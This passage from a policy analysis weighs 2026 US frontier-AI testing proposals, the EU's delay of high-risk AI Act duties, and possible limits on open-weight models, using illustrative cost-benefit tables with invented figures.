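The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second channel. The National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models are good enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. They choose those partners together with the government, so that defenders of critical infrastructure get the model early. All of this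 is voluntary, though Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, points out that the order still sets up a substantial process for government review.

*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House on 30 September. The commitment had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has since agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

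Congress is considering several ways to go further:

| Proposal | Who would test | Power over release | Effect on state laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Still in dispute in September | Government could block certain unsafe models; developers could appeal to a federal court | Overrides them | No text published by mid-September |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Private verifiers licensed by the government | Emergency orders lasting 45 or 90 days | Overrides state laws on frontier safety | In committee |
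| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Private verifiers | Government could block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Summary published |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Developers need approval before release | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Introduced in the Senate |

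The Senate draft comes from talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would give developers a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The Commerce Secretary might be able to ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Klobuchar wants any deal to make developers work with government experts on testing. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework in October (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

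The FRONTIER Act grew out of a draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in June. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that safety groups objected at once. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

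Three House members released the outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the discussion draft that followed to be the strongest of the current bills. The draft would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capability, and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Sponsors will have to start again with any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

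#### The case for each side

The best argument for keeping testing voluntary is that the important developers already take part. There are few of them, they have signed agreements, and they would rather find a dangerous fault before release. A binding rule would add legal costs and delay while preventing little additional harm. Government testers also still have to learn what to test for, and a statute could lock in today's methods. The executive order rests on a similar view, that American AI leads because the government has refused to burden it.

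Supporters of binding rules reply that a developer cooperates only while doing so demands little of it. In a letter to Senate leaders published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition argues that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The coalition asks for government standards, and for independent evaluation before developers use a model internally as well as before they release it. Evaluation before internal use matters because a rule that covers only public release, whether voluntary or binding, would do nothing about break-ins during testing like those of summer 2026.

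Binding rules are not always stricter, though. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have made its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophe. To repeat the June suspension of Anthropic's models on those grounds, officials would have had to use the new procedure instead of export controls. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, similarly argues that a leaked bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now.

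#### What binding tests would have to prevent

A binding rule should get credit only for preventing harm that voluntary testing doesn't already prevent. Leaving deterrence aside, e is again p × c, and p depends partly on the share of models tested.

Suppose developers release 20 frontier models a year and a compulsory 30-day review costs developers and users $100 million per model. K is then $2 billion a year. If the government instead tests each model while the developer is still running its own tests, the release may hardly be delayed, and K might be $200 million. Suppose also that under a binding rule the government tests every model and developers fix 90% of the faults it finds.

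| How well voluntary testing works | Prevented share, voluntary | Prevented share, binding | Break-even H if K is $2 billion | Break-even H if K is $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly: government tests 80% of models, developers fix 60% of faults found; tests find 40% of faults | 19.2% | 36% | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Well: government tests 95% of models, developers fix 85% of faults found; tests find 40% of faults | 32.3% | 36% | $54 billion | $5.4 billion |
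| Equally well, but tests find only 10% of faults | 8.1% | 9% | $216 billion | $22 billion |

These figures can be compared with the FRONTIER Act's threshold for a catastrophe. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, gives that threshold as 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An H of $54 billion a year would equal 54 incidents a year at the $1 billion threshold, or roughly a one-in-twenty chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster. An H of $1.2 billion would equal little more than one such incident a year.

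The third row implies that if a test finds very little, forcing more developers to take it adds very little. People often argue that bad tests are a reason to make testing compulsory, because they show that the present system doesn't protect anyone. But a government that expects to detect only a tenth of dangerous faults would do better to spend the first $200 million on improving the tests. Better tests would then make a binding rule more worthwhile.

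Overriding state laws can change the result as much as anything in the table. In the second row, the binding rule adds 3.7 percentage points to the share of harm prevented. If it also overrides state laws that would have prevented 2% of the harm, the gain drops to 1.7 points and the break-even H rises from $54 billion to about $118 billion. Any savings to companies from dealing with one set of rules would lower that figure. The Senate draft would have this problem, but Trahan's revision avoids it by leaving stronger state laws in place.

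#### Whether the bills could be enforced

The July bill's fines are larger than those in the state laws, and they accrue daily. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million a day for most other violations. Suppose using a model a month early is worth $100 million to its developer, or about $3.3 million a day. A developer that openly defied an order would lose money every day. The fine would deter a developer from secretly continuing to use the model internally only if it thought its chance of being caught was above one in three. Wilful defiance would also be a crime, which should deter executives even when the fine would not.

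An emergency order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and officials might have struggled to make one before the Hugging Face break-in. The reported harm from that attack was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. However, developers must report a loss of control, so officials would at least have had a reason to ask questions.

Another difficulty is that the bill's private verifiers would have to judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This would require estimating H for every model, and experts' estimates of H differ by orders of magnitude. Only companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a verifier. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion but earned only $1 billion would not need one, although its models might be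 just as dangerous.

The SAFE AI Act would grant stronger powers but take effect more slowly. Its emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most of its other measures would begin only after 18 months. If the capabilities of leading models keep doubling every four months, as two studies found for the period since 2024, they will have grown more than twentyfold by then. The wait is less of a drawback if CAISI receives its funding at the beginning, because it could use the time to hire and train staff.

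This decision depends mainly on how often developers skip a voluntary test or ignore a bad result, which outsiders can't currently calculate. CAISI could publish, without naming companies, how many frontier models it tested before release, how many serious faults it found, and how many of those the developers fixed before release. If developers fixed nearly all of them, the case for compulsory testing would require a very high H or a very low K. A single release over the testers' objections would be strong evidence for compulsory testing, particularly if the developer had signed the September commitment.

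### Should the EU delay its duties for high-risk AI?

The EU has already decided to delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These systems include AI used in areas such as hiring, lending, education and policing, and AI that forms part of regulated products such as medical devices. Their providers must manage risks, keep records, use suitable data and make human oversight possible. The duties for the first group were due to begin on 2 August 2026 and will now begin in December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028.

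The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Its main reason was that the tools for compliance weren't ready. European standards bodies were late in delivering technical standards due in 2025, and many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that would enforce the Act. The Commission first suggested that the duties begin once it had confirmed that the standards were available, and no later than the new dates. The final version has fixed dates instead, which makes planning easier for companies but means the duties could still begin before the standards are finished.

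Standards matter so much because the Act sets general goals, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. Without standards, it has to interpret the goals itself and hope that an inspector agrees.

#### What the delay saves and what it gives up

Supporters of the delay can argue that starting on time would have meant high costs and poor enforcement. Companies would have paid lawyers to guess what the standards would require, then paid again to redo the work. Small companies would have found this hardest. Opponents can reply that people are already losing jobs and loans because of faulty systems, and that companies that prepared on time are now worse off than those that didn't. They can also argue that rewarding lateness once may lead officials and companies to expect another postponement.

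An illustration with invented figures shows where each side would be right:

| When the duties start | Yearly cost, K | Prevented share, e | Break-even H |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time, without standards | €3 billion | 3% | €100 billion |
| Once standards and authorities are ready | €1.5 billion | 8% | €19 billion |
| On time, but only registration and incident reports | €0.2 billion | 1% | €20 billion |

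If H is below about €19 billion, the full rule isn't worth having even when everyone is ready. Above €100 billion, it's worth having even before everyone is ready. Between the two figures, waiting for the standards can make sense, but repealing the duties doesn't.

Suppose H is €50 billion. The full rule would then lose €1.5 billion a year if it took effect before the standards were ready, so a 16-month delay saves €2 billion. Once the standards are ready, the rule gains €2.5 billion a year. A second 16-month delay would then lose more than €3 billion, so the case for the first delay does not support a second one at that point.

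This calculation assumes that the preparations take equally long with or without the delay, but a deadline can make people work faster. If H is €50 billion, each year that the rule is ready rather than unready is worth €4 billion. If keeping the original date would have got the standards and authorities ready more than six months sooner, the delay costs more than it saves.

The table's third row suggests that the EU could have required only registration and accident reporting while it waited, since companies can do both without a technical standard for accuracy. At an H of €50 billion, this smaller rule would have been worth €0.3 billion a year. Regulators would also have learned which systems are in use and what goes wrong with them, which they will need to know anyway.

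A delay also has a drawback that lasts beyond December 2027. The Act mostly exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If 500 high-risk systems enter the market each month, a 16-month delay adds 8,000 to the exempt group. AI products rarely stay the same for long, so many of these systems will soon change enough to lose the exemption. But a company could also avoid improving an old system to keep its exemption.

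#### The cost for a single system

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act allows a rough check of K. It estimated that compliance would cost €6,000–7,000 for a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000–7,500 for verification. Users would spend another €5,000–8,000 a year on human oversight. If a system has one user and lasts five years, the total is about €6,800–10,900 a year.

If e is 8%, the duties would be worth having for a system whose expected harm exceeds roughly €85,000–136,000 a year. For a hiring tool that screens 10,000 applicants a year, that threshold is about €9–14 per applicant. Someone who loses a good job because of a biased tool may lose tens of thousands of euros, so the duties would be worth having if the tool wrongly denied a job to perhaps one applicant in a few thousand and nobody better suited got it instead. They would almost certainly not be worth having for a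 tool that sorts 50 internal applications a year.

Human oversight makes up nearly three-quarters of that yearly cost, and it is also the duty most likely to lose value as systems outperform their reviewers. The remaining standards could therefore change the result a good deal. If they let a company check a sample of decisions, or only the ones most likely to be wrong, K would fall much more than if they shortened the paperwork.

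#### Futility, or a need for time

Missing standards and unprepared authorities are weak evidence that regulation is futile, because money and work can fix both. In that respect they are more like New York's poor enforcement of its hiring law than like hidden data centres in a hostile state.

But a delay doesn't by itself give authorities the staff they need, so the case for it depends on how much readier regulators will be in December 2027 than they were in August 2026. Every few months, the Commission could publish how many standards are final and how many national authorities have staff who can examine an AI system. If those numbers have hardly risen by the middle of 2027, the delay is unlikely to bring the expected benefit.

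Once the duties begin, a better test would be for a second team to examine 100 employers that a national authority had already checked and compare the results, as the state auditors did in New York. If the authority had good standards and enough staff but still found only one in twenty of the violations the second team found, critics would have a much stronger argument that the duties are futile than they have today.

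### Should governments restrict highly capable open-weight models?

Nobody can recall published weights, so the arguments about irreversible harm apply fully to this decision. The argument that limits on access gain only months also applies fully. Which of these matters more depends on how long a restriction would keep the capability from attackers and what defenders would do in that time.

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them for now. The bills of late 2026 would give officials more power. The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, presumably including the publication of its weights.

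#### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in November 2024 that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it put the average lag at around three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the gap may have shrunk by less than the difference between them.

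An average lag across many benchmarks can also be misleading about a particular danger. An open model might be three months behind at mathematics and nine months behind at breaking into computers, or the reverse. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore measure the lag on cyberattacks. Developers also use their best models internally before selling them, so defenders who get access only at the public release have a shorter head start than the developer does.

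A restriction is worth only the time it adds to the existing lag. With a three-month lag, defenders already have three months without any rule, provided they can use the closed model while attackers wait for an open one. Attackers can also try to misuse the closed model, but its developer can watch for this and cut them off.

#### What extra time is worth

Take again a model that can find flaws in hospital software. Attackers with an open copy would do damage D each month if no hospital had repaired its systems, and proportionally less as repairs progress. Suppose that keeping the weights private costs researchers and businesses $200 million for every month of delay. The restriction breaks even when

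**D = monthly cost of the delay / average share of systems still unrepaired during the delay**

If hospitals need six months for repairs and open models are three months behind, half the systems are still unrepaired when the open model would appear. Delaying the model another three months would let hospitals finish. On average, a quarter of the systems are unrepaired during those three months, so the delay breaks even when D is $800 million a month. The table gives the results for other invented cases.

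| Lag without a rule | Extra delay from the rule | Time needed for repairs | Average share unrepaired during the delay | Break-even D, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 25% | $800 million |
| 3 months | 1 month | 6 months | 42% | $480 million |
| 3 months | 3 months | 24 months | 81% | $246 million |
| 12 months | 3 months | 24 months | 44% | $457 million |
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | 0% | None, because hospitals have already finished |
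| 3 months | None, because a foreign developer publishes an equivalent | Any | – | None, because the rule gains no time |

A restriction helps most when the natural lag is short and repairs are slow, provided that hospitals use the extra time to make the repairs. When the danger is that AI could help someone make a pathogen, there may be nothing to repair. The unprotected share then stays close to 100%, and the restriction breaks even at $200 million of expected harm a month for as long as it can keep people from getting that help.

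The June executive order could make a lag of any length more useful. It set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to find and check software flaws and coordinate repairs, and it told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. If these programmes shortened the repairs in the third row from 24 months to six, the break-even D would rise from $246 million to $800 million. The better the programmes work, the weaker the case for a restriction, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect.

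Keeping weights private also disadvantages defenders such as Hugging Face, which turned to an open-weight model to analyse the July attack. A restriction that left defenders without such a tool would slow the repairs it was meant to protect. To avoid this, the developer could give vetted defenders access to the model without its usual safety filters, on servers the developer controls.

#### What enforcement would need

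A government has to act before publication. It needs to know which developers have trained a dangerous model, test the model for the skill in question, and be able to stop the release. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have met only some of these conditions. Officials could have held back a model for 135 days, with a 45-day provisional order followed by a 90-day final order, and could have renewed the final order if they made a fresh finding. But the bill would have let a developer publish its report on a model's risks on the same day as the model, so officials could have first learned of the danger when the weights were released, unless the developer had a verifier or had warned them in some other way.

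A restriction also works only if every comparable model stays private, because attackers need only one. Suppose five developers hold such a model and each has a 90% chance of avoiding a leak or theft during the delay. The chance that all five succeed is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If a leak early in the delay would make the restriction worthless, the break-even D in the third row rises from $246 million to about $417 million. A ban on publication would therefore need strict security requirements, which would add to K.

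Foreign developers are the largest gap, since Chinese companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer covers any company in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained a large enough model, but an American court can't stop a company in China from posting a model online. Export controls on chips may slow Chinese developers, and a diplomatic agreement might persuade their government to cooperate. An American ban by itself would help only until an equally capable foreign model appeared. Users might also switch from American open models to Chinese ones, which would hurt the United States and reduce some of its influence over how people build open models.

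Some restrictions can still be useful. If an American developer is about to publish the first open model with a dangerous skill, and the nearest foreign equivalent is six months away, a restriction can delay open access to that skill by up to six months. If the foreign model is already available, the restriction gains nothing and a government should spend the money on repairs. Because the value of a restriction depends on what is already available, this favours deciding separately on each dangerous skill over permanently banning open weights.

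This decision depends on how soon somebody outside the government's reach will publish an equivalent. CAISI could estimate that by running the same tests of dangerous skills on each new foreign open-weight model and recording how many months the model trails the best American one. The decision also depends on how long hospitals, banks and utilities take to install a repair after someone finds a flaw, which the clearinghouse could publish. A lag of under a month on a given skill would nearly rule out restricting the publication of models with that skill. A lag of nine months would make a temporary restriction much easier to justify if most hospitals still hadn't installed the repair after six.
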